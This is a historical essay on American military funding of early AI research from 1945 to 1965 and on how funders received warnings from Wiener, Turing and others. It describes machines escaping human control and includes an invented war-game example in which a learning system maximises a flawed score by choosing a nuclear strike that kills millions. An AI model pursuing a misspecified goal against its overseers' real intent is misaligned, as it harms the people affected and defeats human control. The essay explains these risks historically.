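# Military funding of early AI research and how funders received researchers' warnings

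## Who paid for early AI and what researchers warned of

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build machines with abilities associated with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. From the late 1940s to the early 1990s, the American armed services and the Department of Defense paid for most of this research in the United States, and for the work it grew out of. During this period a number of researchers, some of them funded by the military, warned that such machines could do great harm. Their fears differed, and not all of them wrote to the people who signed the contracts. Judging how the funders received these warnings requires knowing who the funders were, how they gave out money and how a scientist could get their attention.

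### The funding bodies

American universities first did large-scale weapons research during the Second World War. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, counts more than 800 contracts, worth over $330 million, between the government's wartime research office and non-profit institutions, mainly universities. Several naval officers feared that this work would stop when the war ended, and in August 1946 Congress created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) to continue it. ONR's *Records Overview for Researchers* describes the agency as the first permanent American military agency to fund civilian science in peacetime.

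Mina Rees, who set up ONR's mathematics programme, recalls in *The computing program of the Office of Naval Research, 1946-1953* that the Navy gave her no guidelines beyond the founding statute. She thought mathematicians were somewhat unlikely to welcome military money for their peacetime work. Her staff used a broad criterion, looking for first-class mathematics of long-range interest to the Navy.

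The Air Force set up a research office on ONR's model in the early 1950s. It also had RAND, a research corporation that began in 1946 as a joint project with Douglas Aircraft, soon became an independent non-profit, and worked only for the Air Force until 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began their AI work at RAND, and the Air Force paid for nearly all of their first reasoning program, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Navy funded the university laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections.

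The Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. It placed ARPA directly under the Secretary of Defense to keep it out of the rivalry between the military services. Van Atta writes that the agency's task included preventing technological surprise. The department renamed it DARPA in 1972, adding "Defense" to the name. In 1962, ARPA set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. DARPA's *Where the Future Becomes Now* notes that IPTO did no research itself but paid others to do it. The office turned AI from scattered small projects into a large field, mostly by funding a few laboratories that it chose without open competition.

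The military was never the only funder of early AI. The Rockefeller Foundation and private firms paid for the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. The National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for basic research, made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s, though it spent freely on university computing centres.

### How a research contract worked

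When the Pentagon bought research, it usually set requirements and specifications and watched closely whether the contractor met them. ONR and ARPA mostly took proposals they had not advertised for, and could sign with a researcher's university without inviting rival bids. The idea did not always start with the researcher. The Good Science Project quotes Roland and Shiman, historians of a later DARPA programme, who found that IPTO's officials in the 1960s and 1970s went looking for proposals, often by contacting scientists directly.

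The U.S. Congress's *An Act To establish an Office of Naval Research* (1946) let the Navy contract for research and for "reports, tests, models, apparatus" without requiring a performance bond or following a list of older procurement statutes. The Navy could also pay in advance, and money ONR committed in one fiscal year stayed available for four more. Killian adds that other defence agencies generally adopted ONR's contracting principles, and that these paved the way for the National Science Foundation's.

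The programme manager chose projects, negotiated their terms and judged the results. ONR and IPTO relied on internal review and the manager's own judgement, whereas the National Science Foundation sent proposals to outside scientists. At ARPA, a programme budget usually needed only two more approvals, from the head of the office and the director of the agency. According to the National Research Council, ARPA's managers in the 1960s and 1970s were usually academics on two-year tours, with research interests in the fields they funded. A scientist who wanted to warn the military about AI could therefore find himself talking to a fellow academic who expected to return to a university laboratory. The manager would follow the argument easily, but he would also have his own hopes for the technology and might leave before anything came of the conversation.

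Sponsors received reports, and sometimes hardware, in return for their money. The MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 39* (1954) is a quarterly report to ONR on a large computer. It covers mathematics, coding, vacuum tubes, replaced components, courses and visitors, but has no heading for the possible consequences of using the machine. One report proves little about thousands of contracts, but progress reports were plainly not designed for warnings, and a scientist who wanted to warn a sponsor would have had to do so another way.

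A sponsor's real power was its control of the next year's budget. In 1951 ONR planned to cut Whirlwind from $1.15 million a year to $250,000, and the project survived because the Air Force found a use for it in air defence. Sponsors had much less control over what scientists said in public. Killian reports that practically all universities banned secret work from their campuses after the war and moved what remained to separate sites, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. He describes ONR's sponsorship as benign and respectful of academic freedom. Killian was an MIT man, and MIT did very well out of these arrangements, so his account is not neutral. If it is broadly right, a professor on an unclassified contract could publish a warning without asking permission, though it is harder to know whether he could do so without worrying about the contract's renewal.

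ARPA often used other military offices to handle its contracts, so a letter to the office that monitored a contract might never have reached the person who had decided to pay for it. DARPA's *AO History*, a list of the agency's funding orders, includes an $84,000 order from 1958 under a contract number that begins "NONR", apparently an ONR contract. The cover of a report by Caulkins, Cerf and colleagues (1974) lists ARPA as the controlling office and an Air Force laboratory in Florida as the monitor.

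Researchers had better routes to their funders. The 1946 act allowed for a Naval Research Advisory Committee of up to fifteen eminent civilians to advise the Chief of Naval Operations and the head of the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Researchers could also use personal contacts. Emanuel Piore, one of ONR's early leaders, recalled in its *Naval Research Reviews* (1986) that the system worked only because people knew one another from the war and could get things done "by calling a friend to help". This history is harder to write because warnings passed between friends, and the answers to them, may have left no written record.

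### How large the sums were

Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. That figure is roughly consistent with the National Science Foundation's table *Federal obligations for total research and development, by major agency and performer*, in which the Defense Department alone accounted for between 73 and 79 per cent in each year from 1951 to 1959. Adding the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons but also did civilian work, raises the range to 84 to 91 per cent. The exact military share therefore depends on how much of the commission one counts as military.

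The share was much lower at universities, where most of the scientists in this history worked. The Defense Department provided 48 per cent of federal research money spent at universities in 1955 and 34 per cent in 1959, excluding the special centres that universities ran for the government. Unlike academic chemists and biologists, computer scientists mostly had no other source of funding. The National Research Council estimates that the government funded roughly three-quarters of the whole computer field before 1960, and defence was the main reason for that spending.

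AI was a very small part of military computing. SAGE, the Air Force's computerised network for tracking enemy bombers, cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion by the time the last centre opened in 1963. In 1965, ARPA's IPTO had $15 million for all the computing research it supported, including AI. That was about a fifth of one per cent of the Defense Department's research and development obligations for the year. Yet ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and the field depended almost entirely on its funding.

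Given this lopsidedness, senior officials may have thought little about AI's dangers simply because they rarely thought about AI at all. Jack Ruina, the ARPA director who created IPTO, spent most of his time on missile defence, and Licklider ran the office largely without direction from him.

Historians disagree about how far early AI served the military aims of its funders. Haigh is inclined to see AI's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the abundant Cold War funding to their own obsessions. He contrasts this view with those of Yarden Katz, who finds a consistent history of service to militarism beneath the field's technical changes, and Paul Edwards, who argues that ARPA drew AI into an impossible attempt to seal the United States inside a bubble of high technology. The dispute affects how one reads the funders' replies. If Edwards is right, a scientist who objected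 to computers in command of weapons was objecting to the purpose of the programme, and one would expect the funders to refuse politely. If Haigh is right, the military purpose was partly just wording in the proposals, and neither side had much reason to discuss the matter at all. The small sums and light supervision seem to favour Haigh for the early years, though they are better evidence of how the researchers lived than of what the Pentagon hoped to get.

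### Four warnings of danger

The researchers' warnings fall into four kinds. They rest on different assumptions and ask different things of a funder.

One warning was that people might lose control of capable machines. A machine that pursues a goal effectively may do so in ways its makers did not intend, and too fast for them to step in. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry early. Success in the laboratory makes it more pressing, because the risk grows with the machine's ability. A funder who accepted the warning might pay for research on control or hold some work back.

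Another warning was that automation might start or widen a war before anyone had decided to fight. Computers that detect an attack and help direct the response leave people less time to check what is happening, so the trigger might be a false signal or two automatic systems reacting to each other. The machines would not need to be very intelligent for this to happen. The natural remedy is to keep people involved in the decisions and give them time to decide. One impulse behind IPTO was President Kennedy's call for command systems that would be "more deliberate" and "under ultimate civilian authority at all times". Officials who thought this way saw better computing as a protection against hasty war, so they could share the critics' fear but reach the opposite conclusion about what to fund.

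Surveillance and concentrated power differ from the other dangers because they come from a machine doing just what its owner wants. Programs that understand speech or search records would let a government or company watch far more people than it could hire staff to watch. Making the machine more obedient doesn't help, because the limit has to be on the owner, through a law or an outside check for example, and that owner might be the funder.

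The last of the four warnings is about unreliable software in critical use. Large programs contain errors that nobody finds until they cause failures, and some systems can't be tested realistically, since no one can stage a nuclear attack to test a defence against it. The harm comes when people rely on these programs anyway where lives are at stake. A funder could respond by requiring stricter testing, limiting the system's use, or abandoning it.

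Real cases combine these concerns. A software fault that sets off a false alarm and leaves a commander a few minutes to decide belongs under both unreliable software and machine speed. The remedy the critic asked for helps distinguish the two complaints, because better software testing would address the unreliability but not the speed.

All four warnings differ from the claim that AI would not work. That claim had a large literature of its own, and funders acted on it. Haigh describes how American money for machine translation dried up after a damning official report in 1966. Critics who made this claim were telling sponsors that they were wasting money, a problem sponsors already cared about and could solve by ending the funding. Researchers who warned of lost control or surveillance assumed instead that the work would succeed at least in part. The reliability warning was also about failure,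 but the danger it described arose only because people would depend on the systems anyway.

If an agency cuts an AI budget a year after a scientist has warned of disaster, disappointment with the results may have caused the cut, and the warning may have played no part. The National Research Council states that controversy over AI's social, ethical and philosophical implications affected the field's funding environment. That may be true, but the Council's chapter on AI used little material from the funding agencies' own records, so the claim needs checking case by case.

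### Four questions for each case

1. To whom did the researcher address the warning?
2. Did it reach the body that was paying?
3. What did that body answer?
4. Did money or rules change afterwards, and because of the warning?

The first question rules out many warnings, because they appeared in books, magazines and lectures for the general public. It makes little sense to accuse an agency of ignoring a warning that nobody sent it. On the second, the evidence can be a reply, a meeting, testimony before Congress or a citation in an official plan. It is weaker evidence that a programme manager had read a famous book, because he may have taken that knowledge with him when his two-year tour ended. A stricter and fairer test for an organisation is institutional understanding, meaning what its plans, replies, rules and budgets show that it understood. This test misses what was said by telephone,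 which is how Piore's generation did much of its business.

Funders could take a warning seriously and still reject it. If they understood the argument and explained why they disagreed, a critic who might be wrong could not reasonably have asked for more. Some of the critics may have been wrong, and in those cases funders should not be faulted for leaving their budgets unchanged.

Nearly all of this happened in the United States, because that is where the money was. In Britain, by comparison, the best-known verdict on AI was a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for the Science Research Council, a civilian body. His complaint was about what the research could achieve.

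## 1945 to 1958: the first military contracts and Wiener's refusal

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Norbert Wiener did his main military work before ONR, RAND or ARPA existed. In September 1940, during the German bombing of Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and offered to help. He took up the problem of anti-aircraft fire. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) explains that a shell needed up to 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner had to aim ahead of the aircraft. If he assumed it would hold its course, he would miss whenever the pilot swerved. Wiener wanted a machine that could estimate where the pilot would go.

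The National Defense Research Committee, which Bush had founded to commission weapons research, gave MIT a contract in December 1940, and Wiener hired an electrical engineer, Julian Bigelow. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, follows the project through the committee's papers. The first design tracked smooth curves well, but a sharp turn made it oscillate violently. Wiener and Bigelow then tried a statistical method. If x(t) is the aircraft's position now and T is the shell's flight time, the machine had to estimate x(t + T) from the positions it had already recorded. It measured how past positions correlated with later ones and combined the past readings to minimize the average squared error. During the flight, it compared its earlier predictions with the aircraft's actual path and corrected itself.

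The two men demonstrated the machine to the committee in July 1942. George Stibitz of Bell Labs, who supervised the project, recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". Warren Weaver, who headed the committee's work on aiming guns, was unsure whether he had seen "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". The machine was useless to gunners because its method assumed a very long record of the flight, and they had only a few seconds. The method also counted a wide miss as much worse than a narrow one, although any shell that burst more than about ten metres away did no good. On recorded flights it did only slightly better than a far simpler Bell Labs design, and the committee ended the work in January 1943. Wiener's two contracts had cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of what the committee spent on aiming guns.

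The project led Wiener to a more general idea about feedback, in which a device measures the result of its own action and uses the gap between that result and a goal to correct what it does next. A thermostat does this with temperature. An observer on the ground could not tell whether an aircraft rocked because of its pilot, its design or the wind, and the cause did not matter for prediction. Wiener therefore treated pilot and aircraft as a single self-correcting machine, and then described the Allied gunner in the same way. In 1943 he, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a paper that defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at a goal, whether in an animal or a machine. The philosopher Richard Taylor later objected that the definition was far too broad, since it would cover a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. He also asked about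 a roulette wheel weighted to cheat. Wiener and a colleague accepted that the wheel was purposeful, and added only that it was passive, whereas guided missiles and anti-aircraft predictors were active.

Wiener was not the first to see a gunner as part of a feedback system. Mindell quotes a May 1941 letter in which another engineer, Harold Hazen, urged Weaver to study "the human being as a servo", meaning a self-correcting mechanism. Military secrecy bound the engineers, but Wiener's contract had ended and he could publish. He developed the idea into a general theory, which he named cybernetics. The idea was also the starting point for his warning about control in a 1960 article, because a machine that corrects itself towards a goal will keep doing so even if its makers chose the goal badly.

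### "A Scientist Rebels"

Wiener had written a report on the mathematics of prediction for the committee, which circulated it to a restricted list of readers in 1942. After the war, an engineer working on guided missiles asked him for a copy. Wiener refused in a letter that *The Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947. The magazine's editor described the engineer only as a research scientist at "a great aircraft corporation". *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies the company as Boeing.

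Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener (1947) argued in *A Scientist Rebels* that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the atomic scientists had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. Guided missiles, he wrote, could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans.

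Wiener also objected to secrecy. The wartime rules had kept scientists on related projects from talking to one another, and he believed that the same rules in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He knew that he was also acting as a censor by withholding his own work, but he answered that he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

Wiener's claim that missiles could only kill civilians is weak, because they could also be used against ships, aircraft and military bases, and because deterrence was already the main reason officials gave for wanting them. His point about power is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on what a missile can hit. Of the dangers that researchers warned of, it comes closest to concentrated power. Wiener distrusted the missiles' owners but assumed the missiles would do what those owners wanted, and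 he wrote nothing in the letter about a machine escaping control.

Wiener admitted that he could protest only "pro forma". The report belonged to the government, so he told the engineer to request it from the government. He was writing to a contractor's employee and, through the magazine, to other scientists, who he hoped would make "their own independent decisions" if they received similar requests. He was not asking the Army or the Navy to change a programme. Later that year he came closer to addressing the funders in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose title declared the armed services unfit to be "almoners" (distributors of charity) for education and science. The *Bulletin*'s readers were also mostly scientists.

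### What he gave up

The letter made public a decision that Wiener had been moving towards for more than a year. According to Kline's encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert*, he wrote to the president of MIT in the autumn of 1945 that he would leave science altogether because scientists had become the armourers of the military. He may never have sent that letter, and he stayed at MIT. In 1947 the press also reported his refusal to attend a military-sponsored symposium on computers. This was probably the meeting described in *Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), attended by many people from universities, government laboratories and firms such as Northrop Aircraft.

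Most of the money for computers came from the military or from bodies linked to it. Triclot writes that Wiener left the field for that reason and worked on artificial limbs for disabled people. This was his greater sacrifice, because he had been among the first to argue that computers could process any kind of information and could have been a leader in the field.

Wiener's break with the military was less complete than he implied in his letter. Mindell notes that he did occasional military consulting until the early 1950s and that his bitterness faded. He had not been a pacifist during the war either. He proposed filling anti-aircraft shells with flammable gas and suggested ways to firebomb forests and grain crops. In 1949 MIT Press published the report he had refused to send, and it became a foundation of post-war work on estimation and control, much of it military. His refusal kept the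 mathematics from weapons designers for at most two years, and probably less, since they could ask the government for it.

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener considered whether to stop working on the subject and decided against it. In a passage that Kline quotes, he wrote that the ideas belonged to the age and that suppressing them would leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He preferred to educate the public and to keep to fields far from war, such as physiology. He also told Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, of his fears about automatic factories, and for a time the two considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists.

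### How people responded

The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced the letter sympathetically and described Wiener's indignation as typical of many scientists who had served in the war. Fenwick (1947) praised him in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action* for courage rare among American intellectuals. In a second article, in *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) still called the refusal honourable but thought it of limited use, and reported that others with lower moral standards and more consistent logic had "successfully attacked" Wiener.

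The mathematician John von Neumann took government money for his research, and he and Wiener saw little of each other after the war. But Freeman Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, describes a lasting mutual respect. Wiener apparently did not expect his friends to follow his rule. When von Neumann began building a computer at Princeton in 1946, Wiener recommended Bigelow to run the engineering, and Bigelow got the job.

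The military sponsors' reaction is harder to establish. They had little practical reason to answer Wiener, since they already owned the report and had plenty of mathematicians willing to work for them. If an official did argue the point with him, the exchange did not affect the policies described here.

### Newell, Simon and Shaw at RAND

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were both working for RAND when they met. RAND gave them access to JOHNNIAC, one of the first modern computers in the United States, and the help of a programmer, Clifford Shaw. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, credits Shaw with fitting their ambitious program, the Logic Theorist, into the machine's tiny memory. The program proved theorems in formal logic.

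The Logic Theorist usually worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. If that statement was B and the program already had a theorem of the form "A implies B", it only needed to prove A, so A became the new target. Often several known theorems would serve, and each led to further choices, so there were soon too many possibilities for any computer to check. Newell and Simon therefore gave the program heuristics, rules of thumb for dropping possibilities that looked unpromising. A heuristic can discard the line of reasoning that leads to the proof, but they accepted that risk to keep the search manageable. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

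Simon told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. According to *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, they had only simulated the program on paper at that point. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years", leaving a larger share of people to push wheelbarrows. His expectations of what machines would be able to do were thus at least as high as Wiener's, and he went on working with military support.

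One reason may be that the Logic Theorist gave him nothing obvious to refuse. Wiener had objected to a particular weapon, and he could picture what it would do to a city. The Air Force was paying Newell and Simon for a program that proved theorems mathematicians had already proved. Someone who shared Wiener's views on missiles could consistently have worked on it at RAND, unless he thought the source of the money was the problem. Wiener came to think so, but few of AI's founders seem to have agreed with him.

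### Minsky and the Dartmouth meeting

Marvin Minsky, who experimented with neural networks before he turned to symbolic AI, had support from both the Air Force and ONR for his early work at MIT. He later defended military funding, and Haigh cites his claim that Defense Department money did less harm to a researcher's thinking than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have done. Presumably he meant that a civilian department would want a useful product, whereas the military left him alone. His defense addresses the fear that sponsors distort research, but not Wiener's worry about what they would do with the results, since a sponsor that leaves researchers alone can still use their work.

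The 1956 Dartmouth meeting had no military sponsor. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at the college, wrote the proposal in 1955. Minsky and the mathematician Claude Shannon were among those who attended, for up to eight weeks. They hoped to learn how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". Self-improvement was one of the field's stated goals from the beginning, a decade before the statistician I. J. Good described where it might lead.

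The Rockefeller Foundation, which helped to pay for the meeting, had also supported Wiener's early postwar work on cybernetics, with the backing of Warren Weaver, who had lost patience with Wiener's predictor. A researcher who refused military money could therefore still get funding for a summer meeting or a modest programme in physiology. But a full research programme in computing needed far more than a foundation was likely to give, and in the 1950s, as Haigh puts it, the deeper pockets "were usually found attached to military uniforms".

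### How the perceptron learns

ONR began supporting Frank Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron in July 1957, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*, an unsigned history that cites Rosenblatt's later book for the date. Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted to understand how a brain recognises things. His approach differed sharply from Newell and Simon's because the perceptron learned from examples how to tell one picture from another, instead of being given rules.

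A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero gives one answer and a total below zero gives the other. In the form of the method that textbooks now teach, the weights stay as they are after a correct answer and change after a mistake:

new weight = old weight + (step size × correct answer × input)

Suppose a machine classifies cards by whether they have a mark on the right side (+1) or the left (−1). For one card, its three inputs are 1, 0 and 1, and its weights are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4. The total is 0.2 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.2, so it outputs "left", but the mark is on the right. With a step size of 0.3, the first weight rises to 0.5 and the third to −0.1, while the second does not change because its input was zero. For the same card, the total is now 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the machine outputs "right".

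Correcting the weights for one card can make the machine get another card wrong, so it goes through the examples many times. The procedure will eventually find weights that sort all the examples correctly if such weights exist, but otherwise it never settles. This limit became important later, when funding for neural networks declined.

### The Navy's announcement

The Navy showed Rosenblatt's work to reporters in Washington on 7 July 1958. No purpose-built machine existed yet, so he ran the demonstration on a large IBM computer, which learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts. *The New York Times* carried an agency report the next day under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". According to its opening sentence, the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. On 13 July the paper ran a second story,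 "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recounts. Rosenblatt then built a machine, the Mark I, with 400 light sensors.

The opening sentence is now a famous example of official credulity, but the rest of the agency report makes it less certain that the Navy believed it. The claim about consciousness appears further down as Rosenblatt's. He said it would be possible "in principle" to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and knew that they existed. The reporter seems to have turned Rosenblatt's speculation into a Navy forecast. The Navy's more definite plan was for a machine that could read and write, costing about $100,000.

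The report quoted the Navy as promising a device that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", and presented the lack of control as an attraction. Rosenblatt (1958) used almost the same words that summer in his laboratory's magazine, so the sponsor was probably repeating its contractor's description, or both were using a common text. Both meant that the machine would not need an operator, not that it would resist its owners. Even this was an exaggeration for the learning method described above, in which somebody has to supply the correct answers, although Rosenblatt also hoped for perceptrons that would form categories unaided.

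Nobody in the agency report asked whether a machine that could reproduce itself and act without human control might be dangerous. We can infer little from this about what ONR's staff thought in private, since an agency showing off a project to the press has no reason to air its doubts. They may also not have taken the speculation seriously enough to worry about it, which would have been reasonable given that the machine needed fifty attempts to learn left from right. Still, they could have read a warning that learning machines might be hard to control. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a best-seller of 1950, Wiener had cautioned that a machine able to learn would be under no obligation to decide as people would have decided. But he had written the book for the general public, and a Navy official could have read it without connecting it to a contract in Buffalo.

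## 1959 to 1965: the warning that machines could escape control

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines able to think and learn would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". These remarks are quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but thought that even then humanity would feel greatly humbled.

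Turing did not explain in these remarks why a machine built to serve people would escape their control. I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener gave different explanations in 1959, within about six months of each other. Wiener's was more detailed and drew a public reply.

### Wiener's argument in *Science*

Wiener presented his argument in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People had concluded from this belief that a machine's owners could always step in and change what it was doing.

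Wiener's counterexample was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple program of this kind scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as pieces won and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, a human opponent can beat the program repeatedly with the same trick. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and uses those in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such a program was markedly better than its programmer, although it was still clumsy at finishing off an opponent who had few pieces left.

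Wiener then argued that people might be able to understand everything a machine did, given enough time, but that it might finish its task before they could. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Turing's off switch is of little use to such an operator, because he does not learn in time that he should use it. The machine need not be very fast for this to happen. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production.

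The factory also has the wrong goal, since its owner wanted profit but asked for bottles. Wiener applied this point to nuclear war. He thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button, and that simpler automata were probably already in use, though he offered no evidence for either claim. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, as staff officers do, and every game needs a rule for who wins. If that rule differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "on points" but sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

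Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really desire. He advised scientists to use their full imagination to see where new powers might lead, and not to assume that faster was always better. He did not ask any agency to cancel or change a programme, although *Science* was a reasonable place to reach officials as well. The same issue carried a ten-year review of the National Science Foundation and a report that the House had cut its budget, so the journal evidently had readers who followed federal research money.

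### A war game with something missing

An invented example shows how a machine could win on points. Suppose that an air force trains a machine on simulated wars and scores each one with the formula

score = 3 × (enemy bases destroyed) − 2 × (own bases lost)

In a crisis the machine compares two plans:

| Plan | Enemy bases destroyed | Own bases lost | Score | Own civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
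| Strike at once | 40 | 10 | 120 − 20 = 100 | 30 million |
| Accept a truce | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine selects the strike because 100 is more than 0 and the formula has no term for civilians. It has not malfunctioned or disobeyed anyone. More practice would make the problem worse, because a machine that learns gets better at finding high-scoring plans, including ones its designers never thought to forbid.

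Subtracting points for civilian deaths changes the machine's choice only if the penalty is more than 3⅓ points per million deaths. At 3 points per million, the strike scores 100 − 90 = 10 and still ranks above the truce. The designers therefore have to notice what the score leaves out and also give it the right weight, and they have no past nuclear war to check the result against.

Any competent officer would count civilian deaths, so a general who had time to see the table would reject the strike at once. Wiener's argument is strongest when the goal is wrong and nobody can check the machine's choice before it acts. A sponsor could therefore work on the formula or insist that a person approve the plan, even if that slowed the response. An air force that expected an attack to arrive within minutes might resist the second remedy.

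### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, in a short article he called a refutation. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer has laid down.

This argument is stronger than it may look because it also covers machines that learn. Samuel's program changed its own weights, but only because he had written instructions for changing them. If a later program rewrote those instructions, it would be following another instruction that a person had written. Adding more layers does not change this or give the machine a wish to disobey. People are therefore responsible for whatever a machine does. If a badly designed program started a war, an inquiry would need to find out who specified and approved it, and talk of machines taking over would only help those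 people escape blame.

Samuel's own checkers program is a good test of his argument. He gave it the aim of winning, the features to use in judging positions and the method for adjusting their weights. He did not choose the final weights, and he did not foresee all the program's moves, or it could not have beaten him. He intended the program to win, but not by the particular moves that trapped him. Samuel was right about where the aim came from, but Wiener's argument depends only on the maker being unable to foresee how the machine will pursue that aim.

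The program did Samuel no harm because he wanted it to win and could stop the game whenever he liked. Wiener therefore made too much of these games when he claimed that such programs escape "completely effective control". By Wiener's own later account, the program beat its inventor systematically only until he "learned a little more about checkers". This supports Samuel's side of the argument, because it shows a maker catching up with his machine. It would be less reassuring in a nuclear war, which would leave no chance to learn from a loss and try again.

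The machine in the invented war game also does just what its designers told it to do, so Samuel's description of it would be correct even though 30 million people would be dead. His reply does not address the problem of a machine that carries out a badly chosen goal. It does refute the idea of a machine that rebels, which Wiener had encouraged. He had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and had revived the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule mankind.

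Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had written that the danger came from machines that embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he called that conclusion still valid. A war machine with a foolish scoring rule fits that description well, so the two men were probably closer than either realised. They also disagreed little about what computers would be able to do. Samuel expected them to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them.

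Samuel worked for IBM, so his reply did not come from a sponsor. But it gave any sponsor who read it a respectable reason not to worry, and it came from the man whose program Wiener had used as evidence.

### Wiener's last statements

Wiener returned to the subject twice before he died in March 1964. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book with a preface dated August 1963, he defined learning more exactly than he had in *Science*. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some rule, and it learns if it adjusts the rule to do better by some criterion of merit. On this definition a system cannot learn without a criterion, and if people have chosen the wrong one, learning takes the system further in the wrong direction. Most of the discussion had little to do with military policy. Wiener asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, as God plays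 against the Devil in the Book of Job, and whether the creator might lose.

In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he now called the idea of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. He thought the real danger was intellectual laziness, and guessed that people were using computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases. Asked whether military decisions required computers, he said they did, and added that people could use them very unwisely.

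Wiener told the magazine he had no doubt that somebody was considering, from the point of view of learning machines, when to push the "big button". His only stated reason was that the ideas were current, so this was a guess about military planning. He argued that an expert is someone with experience, so there were no experts in atomic war. He called the tendency to program war games with artificial criteria of success "top-level foolishness". He thought the country needed a system that would show what would happen if someone pushed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it.

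A sponsor could have acted on this advice by contracting for a military computer that worked out the consequences of an attack and left the choice to a person. Wiener offered the idea to the readers of a news magazine. He had recently received the National Medal of Science at the White House for his work in mathematics and biology, so he had the standing to take the idea further if he had wished.

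The magazine also asked Robert Fano whether it was time to halt computer technology. Fano directed Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT that ARPA funded. He replied that stopping the technology would be like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people should instead build dams and waterworks to control the flow. He said that a computer, like a knife, was dangerous only in irresponsible hands. Wiener made a similar point about the river to the same magazine, saying that knowledge of computers was irreversible, like the fruit that Adam and Eve had eaten. The knife is a poor comparison for a learning machine, though, because a person controls where a knife cuts. Since Fano ran an ARPA-funded project, his answer is the closest thing to a sponsor's reply among these exchanges, but he received the money rather than granting it, and he was answering a journalist's question about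 a halt that Wiener had not proposed.

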